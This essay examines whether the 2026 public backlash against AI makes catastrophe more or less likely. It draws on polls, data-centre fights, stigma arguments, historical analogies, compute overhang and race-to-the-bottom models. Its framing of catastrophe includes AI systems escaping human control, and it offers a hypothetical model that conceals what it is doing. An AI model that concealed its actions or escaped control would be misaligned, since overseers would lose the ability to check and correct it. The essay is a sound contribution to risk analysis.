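# Does a Public Backlash Against AI Raise or Lower the Risk of Catastrophe?

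## The AI backlash and the question it raises

The AI backlash is the broad public hostility that has spread since 2023 towards artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. People express it in polls, protests, boycotts and votes, in local refusals to host data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI systems) and, rarely, in violence. Its main targets are the developers of the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their leaders, staff and investors.

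People who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about whether this hostility helps. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). One person with this fear might be relieved by the results, because she thinks a handful of companies are building something they do not understand, at a speed the public never agreed to, and that the public has finally found a way to slow them down. Another might worry that the companies will expect tighter rules and speed up before that happens. He also expects the most scrupulous company to give way first and the least scrupulous to take its customers. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how companies behave under public pressure, which is at least partly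 a question of fact.

### How hostile the public is

In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, roughly two in three adults think AI is moving too fast. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* on May 9–11 found one of the higher shares, with 71% saying too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% "not sure" when asked a similar question on February 17–23. By October, 64% said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The parties may be drifting apart. In May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast", while AP-NORC later found about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans did. However, the two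 pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

The evidence for a steep rise in hostility is mixed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Other polls show a flatter trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted June 22–28, in which 52% said AI's growing role in everyday life worried them more than it excited them, compared with 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, however, most of the rise came in the first two years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

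The recent change in opinion is mostly among young people and about local data centres. In the same Gallup series, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted for the Annenberg Public Policy Center between June 16 and July 19. Opposition to a local data centre had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at 39%.

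The most detailed survey of young people is Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which polled 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online from February 24 to March 4, 2026 (margin of error 3.6 points). Twenty-two percent agreed that AI made them excited and 31% that it made them angry, compared with 36% and 22% a year earlier (Axios, *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026). About half used AI at least weekly, the same as in 2025. Anger was much more common among those who never used AI (59%) than among daily users (18%), but daily users' excitement had also fallen by 18 points in a year, so familiarity with AI may not be enough to make people feel better about it.

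### What people are angry about

Jobs top most lists of people's concerns about AI. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults on May 13–15 whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs in the country; 65% said decrease and 18% said increase. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. People worry somewhat less about their own households. In YouGov's May poll, about half of Americans were very or somewhat worried about jobs that they or their families depend on.

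AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI's economic effects. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which 73% of experts were positive about the technology's long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. On the economy as a whole, the split was 69% to 21%. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since an expert can expect AI to improve work and still expect fewer people to be doing it. But with a gap of fifty points, much of the disagreement is real, which helps explain why developers often treat the backlash as a failure of communication and the public often sees their optimism as self-interest.

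Objections to data centres focus more on physical effects. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in a mid-March Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, citing mainly electricity costs, water use and noise. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry behind it.

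People also worry about AI's effects on children and art. In Quinnipiac's March poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI would make education worse. Eight in ten of the 14-to-29-year-olds Gallup surveyed thought AI tools designed to finish tasks faster were at least somewhat likely to make learning harder, and 38% expected AI to harm their creativity. Illustrators, writers and musicians also complain that developers trained models on their work without asking or paying.

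Much of the anger is about who gains from AI. In YouGov's May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities in its poll that month believed AI companies promote the technology to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic, calls this outlook AI populism and says its adherents see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted".

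Fewer Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI than of several other harms. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults conducted October 9–13. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% of greater inequality and 33% of human extinction. Such fears come up even less often when people describe AI in their own words. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, from Fox News, reports that 10% of voters called AI dangerous or said they were afraid of it, down from 16% in 2023.

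One result seems to contradict all this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Probably many people hold this fear without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Telling a pollster who raises the subject that you are "somewhat concerned" about survival takes little effort, and it is poor evidence of what motivates people to attend a planning meeting.

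People's motives for opposing AI matter because developers can settle many of these grievances without reducing catastrophic risk. A company can address its neighbours' complaints by paying for its own power lines and recycling its cooling water, but neither makes its next model safer. But people who oppose AI because of their electricity bills may still support safety rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

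### How opposition reaches developers

Hostile public opinion affects a company only through someone with the power to harm it, usually a politician, and politicians respond to what moves votes. Estimates of how much AI does so vary widely. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck from March for the campaign group America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance but found it rising faster than any other. After the midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told the webinar that Mills covered that AI had driven 1% of votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) drew on exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor. These findings are compatible, because many people will call data centres a major factor and still say that something else, such as prices, decided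 their vote.

A consumer boycott cuts a company's revenue directly, without needing politicians to act. It can target a single company, but rivals can then easily profit. Local refusals to host data centres instead affect the supply of computing power. They raise costs for whichever company wanted the site, whether it is careful or careless with its models.

Legislation can bind every developer in a jurisdiction at once, but none outside it. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues from the history of cars, television and the internet that public alarm about a technology tends to lead to new rules. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who ran on hard-line stances against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in the midterms, which gives that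 claim some support. Laws also take months or years to pass, and the process is public, so developers have time to prepare, lobby or speed up their work.

Staff dissent is rarer than other kinds of pressure but may be stronger for its size. Engineers who can train the most capable models are scarce, they know what goes on inside the company, and they can resign, sign open letters or talk to the press. This pressure depends on staff caring about safety, so it most affects companies that recruited people for that concern.

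Threats and violence affect leaders personally. In April 2026 a man attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a petrol bomb. Three days earlier, according to The New Republic, someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Such acts are very rare, but they could still change how a frightened executive thinks about all critics, including those who only write reports.

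### What a catastrophe is, and why a race matters

A catastrophe here means mass death, the permanent loss of human control to AI, or the permanent seizure of power by a few people using AI. Mass death might result if an AI system helped someone make and release a biological weapon. Humans would lose control if AI systems pursued goals that nobody chose and people could no longer switch them off. A small group could hold power permanently if AI systems obeyed it and it no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. Unemployment and high electricity prices can also ruin lives, but a society can still notice its mistake and change course, which it might never be able to do after one of these catastrophes.

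Many in the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates whose main concern is preventing such outcomes, think that competition makes them more likely. They use "race" to mean competition in which each developer takes fewer precautions for fear of being beaten by a rival. Suppose a company finds that its newest model sometimes conceals what it is doing, and three more months of testing might show why. If its leaders believe that a rival will release an equally capable model in six weeks, they will expect to lose customers and investors by waiting, and perhaps also the influence they hoped to use for good. The rival's leaders reason the same way, so both companies test less than either would have without the competition.

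It is hard to guess whether the backlash raises or lowers the risk. Developers have less reason to rush if public pressure slows them all equally, but if it slows only one, another may take the lead. A developer that expects to face restrictions next year also has a reason to move faster before they take effect.

### From anger to risk

Public hostility to AI can affect the level of risk in six ways. It can delay dangerous systems, which gives safety work more time. It can change which developers lead, because some yield to pressure and others do not (a selection effect). It can set off a rush, as developers speed up before an expected restriction or take steps that no later law can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model). It can divide the people who build AI into camps that distrust each other. It can provoke retaliation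 against critics through lobbying, secrecy and political spending. It can also win concessions, meaning that a developer takes more care because the public or its own staff demanded it. Several of these can happen at once, even inside one company.

No one can measure the backlash's effect on risk by counting catastrophes, because none has happened and there is no world without a backlash to compare with ours. Even a large effect would be undetectable for a long time. If public pressure halved the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through a decade without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%. Ten uneventful years would be likely either way, so they would provide very little evidence about whether the pressure had reduced the risk.

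The evidence therefore concerns the steps between backlash and catastrophe: how fast developers move, how much care they take, how much they hide, and how far they cooperate with one another and with governments. Outsiders can see some of this in release dates, the length of safety testing, what companies publish or stop publishing, and whether they report accidents. Drawing conclusions about risk from any of these requires a further assumption. For example, a slower release lowers risk only if somebody uses the extra months well, and secrecy can protect a dangerous model from theft while also hiding it from inspectors.

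It is also hard to tell whether a backlash caused a decision. A developer that postpones a model during a month of angry headlines may be responding to the headlines, a failed test or a shortage of chips, and its executives will tend to give the reason that makes them look best. The most useful cases are those where the order of events is on record and someone with inside knowledge has explained the decision in a court filing, a leaked memo or sworn testimony.

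## How opposition can slow AI development, and whether delay lowers the risk

Public hostility could lower the risk of catastrophe by delaying dangerous AI, but only if it slows the most capable systems and someone uses the extra time well. People have slowed other technologies before, so there is some historical evidence to draw on.

### How moral stigma could slow AI

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public disgust could hold AI back more than even very harsh regulation. Many forecasts of when developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) treat technical problems as the main obstacle and assume that money and talent will keep coming. Miller thought that supply was vulnerable. People tend to see harmful things as evil and to treat anyone involved with them as tainted. If enough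 people lose their jobs to AI, or feel betrayed or endangered by it, they may come to see AI research the same way. Progress could then slow even where it was technically possible.

He expected narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, to provoke the outrage. Unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers would have the education, the time and some of the savings needed to organise a movement. Deepfake pornography would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists might hack self-driving cars or send drones to kill politicians. Audiences have learned from films to fear intelligent machines for generations, so activists would only need to connect that fear to a new scandal.

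Miller then described how a stigma could deprive developers of talent, money and suppliers. AI researchers are used to high pay and admiration, and many could move to computer games or cybersecurity if their friends and families began to find their work shameful. Investors might stay away too, as some already do from tobacco and weapons. If a large company owned a small and hated AI laboratory, its share price could fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal advice might also refuse to deal with developers, for fear of being stigmatized themselves.

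The fourth is political cover. Miller thought that stigma usually comes before law and makes it possible. Governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War, and to ban human cloning once most people thought it immoral. If people in both the United States and China came to think AGI was evil, their governments might be able to agree to stop it. The stigma would also help enforce the agreement, because people report neighbours they think are doing something evil.

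Miller was predicting a backlash, and he took no position then on whether it would be good. He also ruled out violence, which he thought would make a movement lose its moral standing.

The argument depends on a very intense backlash, and Americans are not close to that. Miller compared the necessary stigma to the one white nationalists face, with parents disowning children who work in AI. Even among young Americans, whose anger has grown, about half still use AI every week. People sometimes despise a company whose products they use every day, but rarely enough to disown a child who works there.

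One of Miller's own comparisons also raises a difficulty for the talent step. He pointed out that behaviour genetics researchers have faced hostility for decades, and that the field now selects for people stubborn and disagreeable enough to put up with it. If the same happened in AI, the researchers who left would be the ones who cared most about what other people thought. The smaller workforce would probably make slower progress, but it might also be harder to persuade.

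### Why the outrage might miss

People who replied to Miller doubted that public anger would be strong enough, or be directed at the right target. The internet and video games brought plenty of sexual and violent content and outraged many of the same groups, but governments did not ban them. AI also pays much better than most of the technologies that people have stigmatised. Human cloning offered uncertain, distant profits, whereas a company can sell a slightly better language model next month. And a ban on AI is harder to write than a ban on cloning, because the rest of the economy depends on computers and "doing AI" has no clear boundary.

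Another objection is that one government may decide its national security depends on AGI and protect its developers from the public. Miller replied in 2023 that the United States was the only country that mattered much in AGI development, so American companies could end the race by stopping. That reply is weaker now. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of a podcast interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes China as America's main competitor and says their competition gives both a strong reason to hurry.

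Even strong, worldwide outrage could be about the wrong thing. If millions of people were furious about deepfakes and their governments responded with strict deepfake laws, a developer could obey every one of those laws and still train a model capable of escaping human control. The incidents most likely to anger people mostly involve someone misusing a fairly weak system, while most of the catastrophic risk comes from much stronger ones.

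Opposition may also come too late. Many people might not take the threat to their jobs seriously until AI is about to replace them. They might then have little time left to act, and workers can't pressure an employer by striking if the employer no longer needs them.

### Whether opposition needs good aim

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of their work, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that badly aimed opposition can still be effective. Someone who only wants to slow down a broad area of activity doesn't need to understand it very well, just as it takes much less knowledge to break a car than to make it run. Few of the people who dislike genetic engineering could explain how it works, but they have still obstructed it. She tentatively expects that efforts to slow things close to AI would slow AI itself.

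The effect of opposition on catastrophic risk depends on what it obstructs. A rule against chatbots in schools reduces one use of AI and probably has almost no effect on the next large training run. Anything that makes computing power, researchers or investment scarce affects every use, including the dangerous ones. The campaign against data centres obstructs something every developer needs, so it has a better target than its supporters' motives would suggest. Most of them are worried about bills, water and noise.

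Grace argues more broadly that societies often delay or forgo profitable technologies, although people tend to talk as if their arrival were inevitable. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) agreed to halt their own work, then adopted guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although a country that did so might gain an advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

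Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, and nobody was campaigning against penicillin. Grace thinks that if such a valuable technology could wait eleven years for no particular reason, people have more choice about technology than they usually suppose.

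She also doubts that a slowdown needs a world government, because much coordination happens when people want the same thing or fear the same disapproval. People stopped wearing Victorian clothes, for example, without signing an agreement. If powerful AI looked likely to kill its makers, most of them would have a selfish reason not to build it, and the main task would be to spread good information. If they remained unconvinced, social disapproval or similar local laws in many places might still be enough.

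### What happened to crops and reactors

Grace's list includes genetically modified food and nuclear power, which people often cite as successes for public opposition. These comparisons are useful but only partly encouraging for anyone who hopes a backlash will prevent a catastrophe.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, when public suspicion of them was high. In those years, farmers in the United States and Argentina planted modified soybeans on most of their soybean land. European opposition greatly affected what Europeans grew and ate, but it did not stop the technology. If the danger had been a crop that could destroy farming everywhere, Europe's caution would have done little to protect Europeans.

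Nuclear power shows a similar split between countries. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from them and China continues to build more. It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown came from public fear. In the United States, reactors became very expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so companies would have cancelled some of their orders without any protests. (Protest probably raised some of the costs, through delays and stricter rules, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.)

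The history of nuclear weapons is more worrying, because the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, several years after many people had turned against nuclear power stations. A reactor is a large building that needs local permission, so its neighbours can try to block it. The public had much less influence over military programmes, which were far more likely to cause mass death. A backlash against AI could likewise slow the products people see without slowing secret or military systems.

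AI resembles both nuclear power and modified crops in some respects. A data centre, like a reactor, stays in one place and needs electricity, land and permits. But a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another over the internet, which is easier than exporting a crop that foreign shoppers refuse to eat. A country that rejected modified crops gave up some cheaper food, while one that rejects AI might fear giving up military strength as well, so it has more reason to look for exceptions.

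### Blocking a data centre and slowing a developer

The local ballot victories of data-centre opponents in November 2026 are a poor measure of how much computing power developers lost. Local contests are most likely where opponents have already organised, so opponents will win more often there than they would across the country. And when one county refuses a project, the developer may build it in another.

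Suppose a company plans to build ten equal data centres within two years. One town refuses, so the company finds another site and finishes there six months late. For half a year it has 10% less capacity than planned, and its only lasting loss is some money. If twenty towns refuse, good sites with enough electricity may become scarce, and the company would then have to accept less total capacity or a much longer wait. Local opposition starts to affect the overall speed of AI roughly when the company runs out of alternative sites.

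Computing power has been growing so quickly that even a real loss of capacity causes a fairly short delay. If the amount available to a developer triples every year, a one-time loss of a tenth sets the developer back by only about five weeks, and a loss of half by less than eight months. Opposition that lowers the rate of growth causes a longer delay. If a dangerous system needs 27 times as much computing power as today's, a developer will have enough in three years when the supply triples annually, and in nearly five when it only doubles. A campaign that slows the approval of every new site could therefore matter more than one that gets a few high-profile projects cancelled.

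A chip shortage may also slow the use of existing models more than the development of new ones. Developers can use the same chips to train new models or to run existing ones for customers. A developer with too few chips might raise its prices or limit how much people can use its chatbot, and keep its most ambitious training run on schedule. The public would then notice a slowdown well before it affected the developer's research. Developers also keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips, and planning committees cannot block those methods.

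Forecasts from late 2026 suggest that the backlash has not yet delayed the most capable AI systems by much. After the midterms, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development down. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2027. Ege Erdil, another researcher, gives a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work, but also about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. All three could be wrong, but their forecasts would make little sense if public anger had already delayed AI by a decade.

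### When extra time lowers the risk

Any delay that opposition causes would give people time to do useful things, which is the simplest argument that delay helps. Grace imagines enormous efforts delaying AI by only a year or two. Each year would still give the world eight billion person-years, and safety research would need only a tiny fraction of them. Governments that refuse to talk to each other may change their minds or lose elections. Public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic, so one year of delay might create the support for several more.

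The value of a one-year delay depends on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If Kokotajlo is right that it is a year away, the delay doubles the time to prepare. If it is fourteen years away, the delay adds only about 7%, and researchers may not yet know which problems they need to solve.

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals will not wait. Scott Alexander made a related objection, that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies. Grace answered the objection about rivals with small games in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds gives up one unit of value. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, but there is some chance that building destroys ten units for everybody. The table shows what Alice can expect at three levels of danger.

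| Chance that building causes a catastrophe | Only Alice builds | Both build | Only Bob builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If there is no danger, this is an ordinary arms race, and Alice should build whether or not Bob does. If catastrophe is certain, she should never build, since winning would kill her too. On these numbers, when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%, she should build if Bob builds and hold back if he holds back. In that range, both can stop without either being tempted to cheat, as long as each believes that the other will stop.

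Grace made the numbers up, and many developers would consider a 45% chance of catastrophe unrealistically high. Bigger prizes would also make racing attractive at higher levels of danger. But the games show that a race depends partly on how risky the players believe it is. If a backlash convinced both players that the danger was real, it could change what each wanted to do, even without a law to stop them. A backlash about electricity prices would not have that effect.

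A more detailed model of hers makes racing look unwise even when AI is much less dangerous. Each player now divides its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, and half of one player's safety work also helps the other. Unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The opponent spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely than the other player to use its power badly. That player's best choice is still to spend everything on safety and certainly lose the race, because doing so gets the winner halfway to full safety. This result depends on the winner using the loser's research. If only a tenth of it helped, losing would look much less attractive.

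Delay can also do harm through what researchers call compute overhang. Suppose a government forbids developers to train anything larger than today's models for two years, while factories keep making chips and the computing power a developer can afford triples each year. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with nine times as much computing power as today's. Without the ban, it would probably have trained an intermediate model after the first year, giving outsiders twelve months to find that model's faults and get used to what it could do. In this example, the ban removes that year of preparation without delaying the larger model.

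Grace describes several versions of this argument. Gradual progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead of everyone else, and helps people judge how much they can trust the systems they use. Safety research may also be more productive when researchers can work on advanced models. If so, a developer with a small lead should save its delay for the end. She thinks all of this is plausible and that each consideration could go either way.

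Whether delay causes an overhang depends largely on what the opposition restricts. A ban on large training runs leaves the chips in place, so it is the delay most likely to cause one. Blocking data centres reduces the supply of usable computing power, so less can accumulate. But chips could still pile up in warehouses or go to other countries, and researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller machines. A long ban on large training runs might also shrink its own overhang, because developers who can't use extra chips for their largest models may buy fewer, and factories may make fewer.

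Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their algorithms, a part of development that local opposition hardly affects, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and a developer that saw its own models going wrong would no longer feel able to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers proceed as fast as they can. Unlike the pause he proposes, a delay caused by general hostility has no set purpose or condition for ending, so its value depends on whether developers happen to spend the time on safety.

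A pause could also come too early. The line introducing Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a country will tolerate only so much delay, and its patience might run out before the dangerous systems exist. Grace hopes instead that one year of delay will win support for more delay. Which view is right may depend on what happens during the pause, since an uneventful year could make the public more relaxed, while a frightening demonstration of AI could make a longer pause popular.

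### Bostrom's fear of stopping for good

Nick Bostrom has a different worry, that opposition might work too well. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but in an interview with UnHerd (2023) he said he had begun to worry slightly that growing attention to the dangers might overshoot.

Bostrom called the result a permafrost, in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. The mechanism he described is close to Miller's. AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything good about it, people go along with the prevailing view, and a ban becomes more or less permanent. Bostrom thought this would be a tragedy because he believes every path to a really great future eventually leads through superintelligence.

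Bostrom thinks a world without advanced AI might be more exposed to catastrophe, though it would not itself be a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or permanent loss of control. Other dangerous technologies may arrive before AI, such as advanced synthetic biology and then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He expects AI to deal with those dangers if it comes first and goes well. Suppose that each of the three technologies carries a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving if AI comes first, but only about a 73% chance if AI comes last and people have to survive all three. Bostrom admitted that the real situation is more complicated, since people also need time to prepare for AI.

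His more recent work looks at delay from the point of view of people alive today. Exame's *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026) explains the central calculation in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If a friendly superintelligence could keep everybody's risk at that level, people would live on average for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Without superintelligence Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy whenever

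(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The inequality compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it does not address whether a temporary delay would be better. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) reports that the paper is mainly about the best time to launch superintelligence and does not recommend an immediate launch.

The same assumptions give a rough idea of how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. People with 40 years left on average have about a one-in-forty chance of dying in the next year. A year's delay therefore lowers their chance of reaching the long life that could follow AI by about 2.5%, and it is worthwhile if their chance of surviving AI rises by slightly more than 2.5% in relative terms. If the risk of extinction today were 20%, a year of safety work would have to bring it down to about 18%. That would be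 hard to achieve in a year of general hostility to AI, but perhaps realistic in a short pause when researchers know what they are trying to fix.

The calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports that when a Wired interviewer objected that extinction would also prevent all future births, Bostrom answered that he was asking only what would be best for the people who exist now. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept far longer delays for a small reduction in risk. The 1,400-year figure also depends on the large assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish disease and ageing.

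Bostrom still sees reasons for caution. In the Watson interview *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he called the problem of aligning AI with human values far from solved and the remaining risk considerable. According to Shortform, he also thinks a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubts that commercial and military competition will allow one. A popular backlash is more likely to produce an early pause with no clear end than the short, late one he seems to want.

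### How likely a permanent stop is

In 2023, Bostrom told UnHerd that overshoot "still seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago". In the same conversation, he said the best level of concern was slightly higher than the level at the time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that most people who fear extinction from AI would agree that never building it would be a tragedy. He put the chance that it is never built at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not too difficult to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He also noticed that some opponents of regulation say that nobody can stop AI and then warn that a little too much fear will stop it forever, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

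They also disagree about how long a stigma lasts. Bostrom thinks a society could get stuck, and that civilisation is unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years while it waits. Mowshowitz doubts that cultural attitudes stay fixed for so long, and Grace finds the idea of a permanent halt so strange that she suspects she has missed part of the reasoning. Some past cases support their doubts. The ban on strep A vaccine trials ended after about thirty years, and many American states have legalised cannabis after decades of disapproval. Even a temporary delay can be terrible, though, as the vaccine delay was for people who might have lived with the vaccine.

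Defenders of caution also point out that extinction, unlike a ban, is irreversible. This is a strong argument if other dangers stay low during the ban, but Bostrom argues that they may not. Mowshowitz answered that today's AI probably makes engineered pandemics and similar threats worse. He expected to worry more about nuclear war than about synthetic biology or nanotechnology for decades, unless AI brought those technologies closer. There may also be safer ways to reduce these threats. If so, only the protection that AI would add beyond those alternatives should count in favour of building it.

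Mowshowitz was more worried that people would become afraid of the wrong things. Rules might then take away useful everyday products while the most capable models continued to improve as quickly as before. Society would suffer much of the harm of overshoot and gain almost no safety. He wanted more precise opposition, and thought that better-aimed rules would let society manage with less fear overall. But if he had to choose between never building AGI and building it at the level of risk he expected, he would choose never to build it. The most risk he would accept to get its benefits was more than 2% but far less than 50%.

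For someone who thinks never building AI would be as bad as extinction, a stronger backlash is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance that AI is never built. Bostrom's remark that concern should rise slightly implies that he thought more concern still met this condition in November 2023. We can't infer from it whether he would say the same in 2026, when the public is angrier.

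## Why pressure may fall first on the more cautious developers

A backlash that slows AI can still make a catastrophe more likely if it mainly slows the more cautious companies. Scott Alexander argued this in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was explaining why people who feared AI were not attacking its makers the way environmentalists attack oil companies. A campaign of shame, he wrote, would "disproportionately harm the companies most capable of feeling shame". He meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People worried about AI had helped found these companies and still mixed with their staff.

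Criticism might slow these companies down, either by persuading their leaders or by making their employees complain and quit. The lead would then pass to a company just behind them, such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction "irresponsible". Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. He expected OpenAI at least to try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by then, even if they took time and money. Tough American laws could similarly let China take the lead and get there in 2048. He admitted he had made up the dates. If the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might matter more than who finished first.

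### Why a small lead leaves little room for caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much it minds a rival winning.

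Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, know each other's strength, and think losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.2. The rival will then choose a level just under 0.3 to beat that score, because an almost 30% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The rival could match that only by taking no precautions.

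In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If both teams hated losing half as much, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6 and reduce the chance of disaster to 40%.

Suppose protests reduce the leader's capability by 0.2 and don't affect the rival. The leader still wins, but by only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The original leader has become more dangerous while staying in front, which differs from Alexander's worry that the lead would pass to somebody worse. If the protests instead reduce the leader's capability to 0, the rival leads by 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, lower than before the protests. Pressure that slows both teams equally doesn't change the chance of disaster, because the gap between them stays the same.

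Extra competitors also make the race closer. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures drop to 50% and 80% when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

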